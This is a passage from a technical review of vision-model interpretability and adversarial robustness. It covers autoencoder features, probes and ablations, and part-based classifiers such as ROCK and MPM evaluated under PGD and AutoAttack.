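Here D is the dictionary, C holds thousands of typical tokens, each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one, and Λ is the deviation, whose size they limit. Stability rose to 0.93, with almost no loss in the quality of the rebuilt tokens. The new dictionary also separated rabbits' ears, faces and paws into different features more cleanly than the usual design did. A measure of how strongly active entries cancel one another fell from 135.7 to 0.012.

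The team chose the rabbit features as examples and did not score them against part masks. Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the constraint itself limits how much the runs can differ. A better test used collages of four objects, for which the experimenters knew the right answer. On DINOv2, the most accurate single dictionary entry for each object was right 94% of the time with the new design and 81% with the usual one. But the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object, and nobody could match the number of entries to the number of kinds of part in ordinary photographs.

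Researchers also disagree about whether a part is a single direction. The notes to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, describe a method that represents "rabbit" as a space of a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. If that is right, an autoencoder that lists ears and face as separate entries divides a continuous space, and where it divides that space may be partly arbitrary.

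### Tests against human concepts

Two studies from 2026 examined whether the features of vision autoencoders match concepts that people use. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, many of them about parts, such as a striped belly or a spotted breast. They also used everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, in which the labels are whole objects. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries, and tested them in two steps:

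1. *Matching.* For each attribute, a search picks up to three entries that together fire on the images with that attribute and stay silent on the others. The score is F1, which combines the share of the attribute's images that the entries catch with the share of their firings that are correct.
2. *Editing.* An image generator changes one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The entries matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off.

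The editing score is

score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed one

where an entry group changes by +1 when it switches on and by −1 when it switches off. Perfect behaviour on the birds would therefore score 2. For the COCO scenes, the generator only removed objects, so the highest possible score there is 1.

Both scores dropped clearly when the team replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, and the editing score fell to nearly zero. Three measures used by other researchers did not consistently pass this check. One of them, the monosemanticity score, hardly distinguished a trained autoencoder from random numbers.

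The trained autoencoders matched the attributes much less well than linear probes on the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained information about the attributes that the autoencoders failed to isolate in a few entries. Groups of up to three entries matched the attributes better than single entries did, so even a dictionary designed to give each concept its own entry spreads some concepts across several entries.

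For one common dictionary design on the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, but the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. The more entries there are, the more likely it is that one happens to coincide with an attribute, for instance because it responds to a kind of bush where birds with spotted breasts tend to sit. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their largest had about an eighth as many entries as the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel, Wang and colleagues, so the features in that dictionary need this kind of check at least as much.

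The matching rule may be unfair to dictionaries that represent parts well. It treats a group of entries as active when any one of them fires. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly that an autoencoder splits into one entry for stripes and another for the belly. A bird has a striped belly only if both are present in the same place, but the rule accepts either entry alone, so it would also accept a striped wing. The embeddings also cover whole images, so the test can't show whether a belly feature fires on the belly.

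*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), the second study, tests the hypothesis that a layer's activations are sums of a few features from a large dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a human concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues point out that researchers usually check only the mathematical conditions, namely that the dictionary has many more entries than dimensions, that the entries are nearly perpendicular, and that few are active at once. A dictionary can meet all of these conditions without containing any entry that a person would recognise.

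They therefore adapted a score from research on language models. A captioning model describes each cell of a grid laid over an image. A language model is given the captions and activation levels for five images that strongly activate a feature, and proposes what the feature represents. A language model then uses that proposal to predict the feature's activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The team applied the score to DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer on three image collections, and checked it in a user study.

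The established measures, including sparsity and accuracy of reconstruction, correlated neither with one another nor with the new score. A good result on any one of these measures is therefore poor evidence that people can interpret the features. The lack of correlation doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the dictionary or the measure might have been the wrong one. The new score can credit only what a caption mentions, and a caption of a car's side may well leave out the wheel arch.

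Hidden part representations come without names, so people have to name them and then test each name, preferably with part masks and edited images. Neither test is possible for parts that nobody has labelled, such as many parts of everyday objects.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's success comes from its own training in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which concerns language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word gets which label. They call the difference between the two results selectivity:

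selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A vision version could randomly reassign PartImageNet's object-specific parts to its 40 groups, so that cat heads, bus wheels and bottle necks might share a label. If a probe learned these random groups almost as well as the real ones, the layer would evidently distinguish many kinds of region, but this would be little evidence that it represents "head" as something cats and birds share. This control complements the earlier comparison with an untrained network.

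Neither check shows that the network uses the part. Suppose the two-unit layer with wheels, windows and doors feeds a final score for "car", which equals the second unit's activation. The wheel direction is (1, 0), so a wheel adds nothing to the score, even though a probe could detect wheels perfectly and with high selectivity.

When the last step is linear, one can calculate how much each dictionary entry contributes. If u holds the classifier's weights for one category, then

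score = u · x ≈ Σₖ zₖ · (u · dₖ)

apart from constant terms. Each product is the entry's activation times the match between its direction and the classifier's weights. Fel, Wang and colleagues used this calculation to rank the features for each category, and it is how they found the "Elsewhere" features. It answers the sceptic for the last step of the decision, except for the part of the token that the dictionary fails to rebuild. But a part may do its work earlier. In the car circuit of InceptionV1, wheel units feed a car unit in the next layer. The wheel could then matter a great deal to the decision without appearing in the last layer at all.

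### Removing features

To test whether an earlier layer's wheel feature matters, researchers can remove it and see what changes. The simplest way is to subtract the activations' component along the wheel direction d:

h′ = h − (d · h) · d

Superposition makes removing a part's direction less precise than it looks. In the three-part example, a token that shows only a window has activations (−1/2, √3/2). Removing the wheel direction changes them to (0, √3/2), which lowers the window reading from 1 to 3/4 even though the token shows no wheel. If the model then gives a different answer, the weaker window reading may be the cause. With a sparse autoencoder, one can subtract only the wheel entry's contribution, zₖ · dₖ, which is zero here.

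Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, used autoencoders in this way to remove whole groups of features from CLIP's patch tokens. To separate local features, which depend on the patch itself, from context features, which depend on the wider image, they took two crops of each image, offset by one patch, and compared where each feature fired on the patches common to both. Local features fire on the same patches in both crops, while context features tend to fire on different ones, even though the patches are identical.

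They then removed one group at a time and trained linear probes on what was left. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and mean overlap with the correct regions on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label.

| CLIP model | ImageNet, nothing removed | Local removed | Context removed | ADE20K, nothing removed | Local removed | Context removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 74.8 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
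| L/14 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| L/14, larger images | 80.7 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

Removing the local features reduced the probes' overlap on ADE20K by 38 to 55%. Naming the object depended much less on those features, and for the model with larger images, accuracy rose by two points without them. If the local features include those for wheels and ears, as seems likely, a classifier can do without much of the part information in CLIP's tokens. This fits the sceptic's third premise, since the information was present and easy to read.

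However, the experiment can't show which features the original probe relied on for a particular decision. Ro and colleagues trained a new probe after each removal, and the new probe could use evidence that the old one had ignored. Their results therefore show only what the remaining features can support. The local group was also larger, with 17,329 of the 24,576 features in the smallest model, so removing it took away more of every kind of information. It also contains textures and colours as well as parts.

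A test of whether a network uses a representation must leave the rest of the model unchanged. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this when they set single filters of AlexNet to zero, and so did Olah when he removed a detector of heads and necks from InceptionV1. However, a unit may almost never be zero when the others are active, and the network may then fail simply because the combination of activations is unfamiliar. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another image, reduces this risk. Fel, Lubana and colleagues raise a related worry that a dictionary direction unlike any real activation may not engage any mechanism in the model, in which case intervening along it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

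If removing the wheel feature has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may never have used the feature or may have had a second one. Many neurons have to change before a language model loses a fact, which suggests that such backups are common.

### How far the argument goes

Part information is often spread across many units, but this supports little of the conclusion. It rules out reading parts from one unit at a time, but linear probes can combine many units. If Cammarata is right about vision models, the spread may not even be a serious inconvenience. The lack of names is a bigger problem, because every label that a person attaches to a feature is a hypothesis, and the tests by Klotz and colleagues suggest that many such hypotheses would fail. This makes interpretation harder, but still possible wherever part masks exist.

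The sceptic's argument depends on the possibility that a part can be read from a hidden layer even though the model doesn't use it. This is a sound objection to relying only on inspection, because probes, heat maps and dictionaries can't distinguish a part that the model used from one that it merely represented. The argument fails in principle once researchers also intervene, since removing a feature and leaving the rest of the model unchanged tests whether the model used that feature, which the sceptic says nobody can know.

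To demonstrate this for wheels, for example, a researcher would have to match a feature to wheel masks on new photographs, edit the wheels out of some images to confirm that the feature responds to them, and remove the feature from the unchanged classifier. The score for "car" would then have to fall by more than when a random feature of similar strength is removed. None of the vision studies above does all of this for a named part. Olah's head-and-neck detector comes closest. It was a single unit in an unchanged network, and removing it caused the errors one would predict, but nobody measured how well it matched heads.

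## Classifiers that decide from named parts

To learn which parts an ordinary classifier used, researchers have to find a feature for each part, name it and then remove it. A named-part model should save them much of this work, because its parts already have names and it uses them to decide. In 2022 and 2023, two teams also reported that such models are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. Both teams compared them with ResNet-50 and similar networks on small datasets, because nobody had yet labelled parts for all of ImageNet.

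### Adversarial examples and defences

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which researchers added noise to a photograph of a truck. The noise was too faint for people to notice, but AlexNet labelled the picture an ostrich.

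Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, describe the most common attack as a search for the change δ that does the most damage within a fixed limit ε:

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training normally reduces. Colour values in an image file run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8.

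Attackers usually search with the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then returns any value that has passed the allowed limit to that limit. AutoAttack, the usual test in this research, combines several gradient attacks with one that uses only the model's output scores.

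The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. At each step, the program attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the results:

θ* = arg min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In one experiment described below, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 92.9% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack at 8/255. After adversarial training, it scored 74.7% on clean images and 37.7% under attack. A variant called TRADES lets engineers adjust the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy. It trains on clean images and adds a penalty, with weight β, for any difference between the model's outputs on an image and on its attacked version. A larger β usually raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so a fair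 comparison of two models has to consider both.

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tests of robustness need such attacks because a defence can disable the gradient without making the model robust. For example, if a model's last step turns a score into a yes or a no, most tiny changes to the image don't change the answer. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even if a change within the limit would flip the answer. Many early defences blocked the gradient like this and failed once attackers worked around the blocked step.

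Named-part models begin with a segmenter, a network that labels every pixel, and segmenters have a poor record against adversarial attacks. Halmosi and colleagues retested segmenters that other teams had reported as robust, using ten attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image. Models trained on equal shares of clean and attacked images labelled about 90% of pixels correctly on clean PASCAL photographs, but almost none under attack. Models trained only on attacked images labelled 39 to 48% correctly under attack, but most of those pixels were background. Excluding background, the figure was 8 to 9%.

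### A segmenter and a small classifier

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a two-stage model. A segmenter containing a ResNet-50 first turns the image into one map for each kind of part and one for the background. A small classifier then names the object from these maps alone. The model has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for a plain ResNet-50, so any advantage is unlikely to come from size.

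The team concentrated on two versions of the classifier. The downsampled version averages each map down to a grid of 4 by 4 cells and passes the result through three small layers. The bounding-box version reduces each part's map to five numbers: a score for how strongly the part appears within the object, the two coordinates of its centre, and its vertical and horizontal spread. If p(h) is the share of the part's map that falls in row h, the vertical centre m and spread s are

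m = Σ p(h) · h

s = √(Σ p(h) · (h − m)²)

A head spread evenly over rows 10, 11 and 12 would have its centre at row 11 and a spread of about 0.8 rows. The horizontal numbers are computed the same way from columns. With the 40 grouped part labels of PartImageNet, the classifier would receive 200 numbers per image. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the whole model.

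The two stages train together on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − w) · L_class + w · L_parts

L_class penalises a wrong category, L_parts penalises wrong pixel labels, and w lies between 0 and 1. Adversarial training searches for the altered image that most increases L_class, then computes both losses on it. The segmenter therefore has to learn to mark the parts correctly even in attacked images.

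The parts in this model belong to particular kinds of object. A bird's head and a quadruped's head have separate maps, so a pixel labelled "bird head" already identifies the object as a bird. The segmenter must therefore do much of the recognition, and the small classifier mostly has to combine the segmenter's predictions. In Biederman's theory, by contrast, a cup and a pail share the same parts.

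### Results at 8/255

Sitawarin and colleagues used three datasets. For PartImageNet, the model had to sort images into the dataset's 11 broad groups, such as birds and reptiles. The team split the images at random, so the same animal species appeared in training and testing. For Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the model had to tell people from vehicles, and for PASCAL-Part, it had to distinguish five kinds of object. The table compares the bounding-box version with ResNet-50, on clean images and under AutoAttack.

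| Dataset | Adversarial training | ResNet-50, clean | Part model, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | Part model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | PGD | 74.7 | 86.5 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| PartImageNet | TRADES | 90.6 | 90.8 | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 79.5 | 94.2 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7 | 97.1 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| PASCAL-Part | PGD | 47.1 | 52.2 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
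| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2 | 88.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 |

With PGD training on PartImageNet, the part model gained nearly 12 points of clean accuracy but only 1.5 points of adversarial accuracy. This is partly because the team tried nine values of w and reported a model whose adversarial accuracy was close to ResNet-50's, so most of the improvement was bound to appear in clean accuracy.

The TRADES comparison instead holds clean accuracy roughly equal, at about 91%. ResNet-50 has hardly any robustness left at that level, and the part model's adversarial accuracy is about three times as high, at 24.1% against 7.7%. In the team's other runs, at about 85% clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy is 39.0% for the part model and 27.5% for ResNet-50, so the gap narrows from 16.4 points to 11.5.

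At this limit, the part stage did not protect the model without adversarial training. With ordinary training, the bounding-box model scored 95.4% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack, as ResNet-50 did.

The team tried to find stronger attacks. One added the segmentation loss to the attacker's objective, which made the attack weaker. Another made the segmenter output the parts of the wrong object, then used the resulting image as a starting point for attacking the whole model. Even the best of these attacks was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 43.3% accuracy on PartImageNet compared with 39.2%. When the team raised the perturbation limit to 32/255, accuracy fell below 2%, as it should if the gradient works properly. These checks make it unlikely that a blocked gradient explains the results.

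Sitawarin and colleagues also ran three tests without an attacker. They trained each model in the ordinary way ten times, from different random starts, and reported the average accuracy:

| Test on PartImageNet | ResNet-50 | Bounding-box part model |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise, snow and 12 other corruptions | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Object pasted onto the background of another class | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| Photographs repainted in other textures | 40.6 | 45.7 |

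The part model did better on all 15 corruptions. Its clean accuracy was also about a point higher, and accuracy on all three tests tended to rise with clean accuracy, so a small part of its lead may come from being a better classifier overall. The background result does not seem to come from the separate background map, which lets the classifier ignore the scenery. When the team deleted that map from the downsampled model, its score on this test hardly changed (64.2% against 65.1%). The team also chose training settings separately for each test, using scores on that same test, which probably raises every model's results a little.

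### What the part labels added

The part model differs from ResNet-50 in its architecture and in its extra labels. To separate the effects of these two differences, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the part model with w set to zero, so that it received no information about parts. They also tried several other variations, all with PGD training on PartImageNet.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
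|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Bounding-box model, no part labels | 78.1 | 39.9 |
| Bounding-box model, part labels | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| Downsampled model, no part labels | 76.9 | 39.6 |
| Downsampled model, whole-object masks | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Downsampled model, part labels | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Downsampled model, part labels, positions discarded | 83.9 | 39.9 |
| Classifier that bypasses the part maps | 86.1 | 38.9 |

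Adding part labels raised the bounding-box model's clean accuracy by 8.4 points and slightly lowered its adversarial accuracy. The model's small gain in adversarial accuracy over ResNet-50 came from its architecture, since the gain was there without part labels. Clean and adversarial accuracy trade off against each other, so higher clean accuracy at the same adversarial accuracy is still an improvement, and TRADES can convert some of it into robustness. The team did not repeat this ablation with TRADES, so it is unknown how much of the 16-point gap comes from the labels.

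Most of the benefit of part labels seems to come from marking where the object is. In the downsampled model, masks of whole objects raised clean accuracy from 76.9% to 83.5%, about three-quarters of the gain from part masks. Dividing the object into parts may help a little more, but the remaining 2.1 points are no larger than the effect of changing w. At w = 0.5, the model with part labels scored 83.9% and the one with whole-object masks 82.8%.

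The small classifier did not need the arrangement of the parts either. The team intended it to use the size and position of each part, but shrinking every map to a single number, which erases all positions, gave the same accuracy as the 4 by 4 grid with the same settings. This makes sense if the label "bird head" is already enough to identify the class. The segmenter may still use arrangement to recognize a bird's head, but we can't tell from this design whether it does.

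The result in the bottom row of the table fits least well with the idea that the decision should pass through named parts. One branch of that model draws the part maps, while another classifies the object from the hidden features that the maps come from. It did about as well as the models that decide from the maps, so training on part labels seems to matter more than the explicit stage. The models in the next section are based on this idea. However, the downsampled classifier did slightly worse when it received the original image along with the maps, which is some evidence for deciding from the maps alone. Sitawarin and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the image to offer attackers a way around the more robust segmenter, but they leave the actual cause open.

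Training doesn't require exact part labels for every image. The downsampled model reached 84.9% clean and 39.8% adversarial accuracy when only 2,000 of the 20,000 training images came with masks and a separate segmenter labeled the rest. With rough boxes around the parts instead of exact outlines, it reached 84.1% and 39.7%.

### ROCK and its linkage rules

The other model replaces the small classifier with rules that people wrote. It is called ROCK, short for "Recognizing Object by Components with human prior Knowledge", and Li and colleagues presented it in 2022 as an attempt to imitate Biederman's account of human vision. Its rules state which parts of an object should touch. A bird's body, for instance, should touch its head, wings, tail and feet. ROCK processes an image as follows:

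1. A segmenter gives each position on a grid of 28 by 28 a probability for every kind of part and for the background. As in the model of Sitawarin and colleagues, each part belongs to one category.
2. For each category in turn, ROCK considers only that category's parts. It labels a position with the most probable of them, unless the background is at least as probable as all of them together.
3. For each part, ROCK keeps the largest connected region and discards the rest as probable mistakes.
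4. A rule matches if the regions of its two parts touch. The rule's confidence P is the sum of the part probabilities over both regions, so large parts count for more than small ones.
5. Each category receives a score, and the highest score wins.

The score of category c is

S_c = Σ N_r · match_r · P_r / Σ N_r

where r runs over the category's rules, match_r is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it doesn't, and N_r is the number of times the linkage occurs in the training images. A link that is often hidden in photographs, such as one to a cat's leg, therefore carries less weight than one that is nearly always visible.

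Suppose that birds and cats have two rules each, with these invented numbers:

| Category | Rule | Weight N | Matches? | Confidence P | N × match × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Head touches body | 900 | Yes | 40 | 36,000 |
| Bird | Wing touches body | 300 | No | – | 0 |
| Cat | Head touches body | 800 | Yes | 20 | 16,000 |
| Cat | Leg touches body | 200 | Yes | 25 | 5,000 |

The bird's score is 36,000 / 1,200 = 30 and the cat's is 21,000 / 1,000 = 21, so ROCK predicts "bird". If it just added up the confidences, the cat would score higher, 45 to 40. The weights make one strong match on a common link count for more than two weaker ones.

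The example also shows why ROCK is hard to attack with gradients. If an attacker opens a gap between the bird's head and body, the rule stops matching and the bird's score drops straight from 30 to 0. Before then, the gradient of the matching step is zero, so the attacker can't use it to discover that a gap would help.

### Attacks on ROCK

Li and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD would fail for this reason, so they designed five adaptive attacks. Four attack the segmenter, pushing its labels away from the correct ones, towards the labels of another image, towards background everywhere, or towards random labels that break the parts into fragments. The fifth ignores the yes-or-no matching and attacks the rest of the score. They reported results for whichever attack did the most damage. They also ran AutoAttack, giving its gradient-based components the gradient from their strongest attack.

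The fairest comparison is with the network that ROCK uses as its segmenter, trained instead to classify whole objects. In the results below, neither model had adversarial training, and the attack limits are far smaller than 8/255. The smallest, 0.5/255, is half the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. The experiments used ten categories from PASCAL-Part and 125 from PartImageNet.

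| AutoAttack | Limit | Same network without parts | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | None (clean images) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| PASCAL-Part | 1/255 | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| PASCAL-Part | 2/255 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| PartImageNet | None (clean images) | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| PartImageNet | 0.5/255 | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| PartImageNet | 1/255 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

ROCK does better in each case, but it is still not robust. Changing each colour value by 2 is enough to lower its accuracy from 80.7% to 5.7%. Adversarial training helps both models. After this training, ROCK scored 11.8% on PartImageNet under attacks of size 8/255, and the network without parts scored 10.4%. With a refined version of TRADES, ROCK scored 17.3% and the network without parts 9.7%, although a larger ordinary network, ResNeXt-101, reached 14.2%.

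An ablation shows where the gains come from. It used PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the numbers are a little higher.

| Version | PASCAL-Part, 1/255 | PASCAL-Part, 2/255 | PartImageNet, 0.5/255 | PartImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object label per image | 5.4 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 5.4 |
| Object label for every pixel | 14.4 | 2.8 | 24.9 | 6.0 |
| Part label for every pixel, no rules | 19.4 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 8.8 |
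| Rules without weights | 27.5 | 8.1 | 30.9 | 10.7 |
| Full ROCK | 28.2 | 8.6 | 31.3 | 10.7 |

On PASCAL-Part at 1/255, labelling pixels instead of whole images adds 9 points, dividing objects into parts adds 5, and the rules add 8. At 2/255, nearly all of ROCK's remaining accuracy appears only with the rules. But the rules also introduce the yes-or-no step, which forces the attacker to use a substitute instead of the true gradient of the score. The gain from the rules may therefore mean that ROCK is more robust, or only that the attack is less effective.

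In a 2026 article on PartImageNet++, which shares two authors with the ROCK paper, Li and colleagues write that ROCK's non-differentiable process could lead to an overestimate of its robustness. Their own model has no non-differentiable process. They don't present a stronger attack that proves ROCK's robustness was overestimated.

Attacks that need no gradient offer a partial check. RayS uses only the predicted category, so zero gradients do not affect it. At 4/255 on PASCAL-Part, it reduced ROCK's accuracy to 22.5% and that of the network without parts to 12.2%. ROCK's advantage was larger under SPSA, which estimates a gradient from many small random changes. There, ROCK kept 60.5% accuracy and the network without parts kept 34.7%. ROCK's lead under RayS suggests that its robustness is partly real. But RayS is weaker than attacks that use the model's internals. On the part model of Sitawarin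 and colleagues, it left 71% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 39.4%. A better adaptive attack on ROCK could still remove much of its advantage.

Another experiment suggests that the robustness depends little on the human names. The team replaced the part masks with regions found by an unsupervised method and derived the rules from the regions that touched in at least 90% of the training images. On 45 categories for which the regions looked reasonable, this version scored 19.6% at 1/255, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with real part labels and 7.3% for the network without parts. Its clean accuracy dropped from 69.1% to 61.0%. Unnamed regions thus preserved most of the measured robustness, though this version has the same yes-or-no step as ROCK.

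### Texture bias and the shape explanation

Both teams suggest that part labels lead a model to rely on shape instead of texture, and that shape is harder to alter with small changes to pixels. The idea rests on an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used a technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually identified the object by its shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified it by its texture, a preference called texture bias. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), training on images with added blur, noise and colour distortion substantially reduced this bias, while training on random crops increased it.

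ROCK did rely more on shape in a test of this kind. Li and colleagues gave pictures of people the texture of dogs and had the models choose between the two categories. ROCK chose "person" for 45.9% of the pictures, compared with 22.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Sitawarin and colleagues used repainted photographs made with the same technique.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original experiment was unfair to the networks. The transferred texture often carried colours and bits of outline from its source, and it took up more of the image because it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

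Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, which they describe as part-level shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. They then measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept on 16 everyday categories, and tested 20 people on the same images.

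| Share of accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. If so, an ordinary ResNet-50 already uses roughly the kind of information that part labels are meant to provide.

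The interventions were not equally strong, though. By the team's own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would therefore seem to rely more on shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. The experiment is good evidence that these networks don't recognise objects by texture alone, but weaker evidence that they rely more on shape than on texture.

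*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the stylised images, based on a study in which 88 participants agreed poorly on which texture such an image contained. Kim, Lee and colleagues also object to limiting a model to a few categories, because it might otherwise choose a category outside that set. ROCK's test allowed only two categories. Measuring accuracy on repainted photographs, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, avoids the forced choice between shape and texture, but it still depends on style transfer, which can change outlines as well as textures.

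Kim and colleagues built cleaner test images that show either a shape or a texture, and used them on 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Adversarial training appeared to shift the model strongly towards shape on the old images, but made no significant difference on the new ones. If this is right, a network can become robust without coming to prefer shape. But the team expected this result and counted it as a sign that the new test works, so it can't also serve as independent evidence.

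The results of Sitawarin and colleagues raise a more direct objection, because scores on their texture test did not track robustness to attack. Part models with ordinary training scored 4 to 5 points higher than ResNet-50 on the test's repainted photographs, but models trained that way had zero adversarial accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training made the part models robust but did not improve their texture test scores.

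Sitawarin and colleagues base their argument for shape on the part maps of attacked images. In successful attacks, most of the object's pixels changed to the wrong label, but the outlines of the parts stayed roughly in place. They suspect that these stable outlines account for the model's robustness. But the model misclassified these images even though the outlines were stable. The small classifier depends on the labels, so a quadruped's head that keeps its outline but is labeled "bird head" counts as evidence for a bird.

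## Part labels used in training but not in the decision

When Sitawarin and colleagues let a classifier bypass the part maps, it did about as well as the models that based their decisions on them. Part labels may therefore help mainly by changing what the hidden layers learn, in which case a model needs them only during training. Li and colleagues tested this on all 1,000 ImageNet categories with the Multi-scale Part-supervised Model (MPM), introduced with PartImageNet++. During training, small side branches predict part masks from the hidden layers. Removing these branches after training leaves an ordinary ResNet-50.

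They objected to models that decide from part maps for two practical reasons. Such a model needs a map for each of the 3,308 kinds of part in PartImageNet++, more than three times the number of categories it distinguishes. It also predicts those maps from its last and coarsest layer, so the detailed masks used in training have to be shrunk to that layer's resolution.

### How MPM learns from part masks

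MPM needs a part mask for every training image, but PartImageNet++ covers only 100,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million. Li and colleagues therefore trained a segmenter on the hand-drawn masks and used it to generate masks, called pseudo-labels, for the remaining images.

The segmenter outlines regions and gives each one a probability for every kind of part. Because ImageNet's label identifies the object, a category filter sets the probabilities of all other objects' parts to zero. Suppose a region in a photograph of a cat scores 0.5 for "dog head", 0.3 for "cat head" and 0.1 for "cat body". The filter sets the "dog head" score to zero, so the region is labeled "cat head". Measured against hand-drawn masks the segmenter had not seen, the filter raised average precision from 37.2 to 40.7 out of 100, so the pseudo-labels are usable but far from perfect.

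For an image 224 pixels wide, the last three blocks of ResNet-50 produce feature maps of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions. A side branch at each block predicts which part lies at each position, and training compares the prediction with the mask, reduced to the same grid. One position covers 8 by 8 pixels on the finest grid and 32 by 32 on the coarsest, so a small ear can disappear from the coarsest mask. The finer maps come from earlier layers, whose features carry less information about what the object is, so top-down connections add features from the deeper blocks.

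The training loss is

L = L_class + λ · (L₂₈ + L₁₄ + L₇) / 3

where L_class penalises a wrong category, the other three terms penalise wrong parts on the three grids, and λ is 1. As in the model of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attack during adversarial training targets only L_class, while the weights adjust to reduce the whole of L. The branches therefore have to find the cat's head in a picture altered to stop the network from recognising the cat.

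### Results on ImageNet

The baseline is the same network with the same training recipe but no part loss. Both models were trained against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255. Li and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. They also tested three attacks not used in training. One raises the limit per pixel value to 8/255. The other two limit the total change to the image, measured as the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁) or the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ₂). A third model was trained with masks of whole objects instead of parts.

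| Accuracy | No masks | Whole-object masks | Part masks (MPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| 4/255 | 38.1 | 37.3 | 39.1 |
| 8/255 | 12.6 | – | 13.6 |
| ℓ₁ attack | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| ℓ₂ attack | 21.6 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3 | – | 20.8 |

Part masks improved every score, by 1.0 point at 4/255 and by 1.5 on average. The largest gain was 2.7 points against the ℓ₂ attack, but whole-object masks account for 2.0 of those points and for most of the gain against the ℓ₁ attack. Dividing the object into parts made a clear difference only at 4/255, where whole-object masks lowered accuracy.

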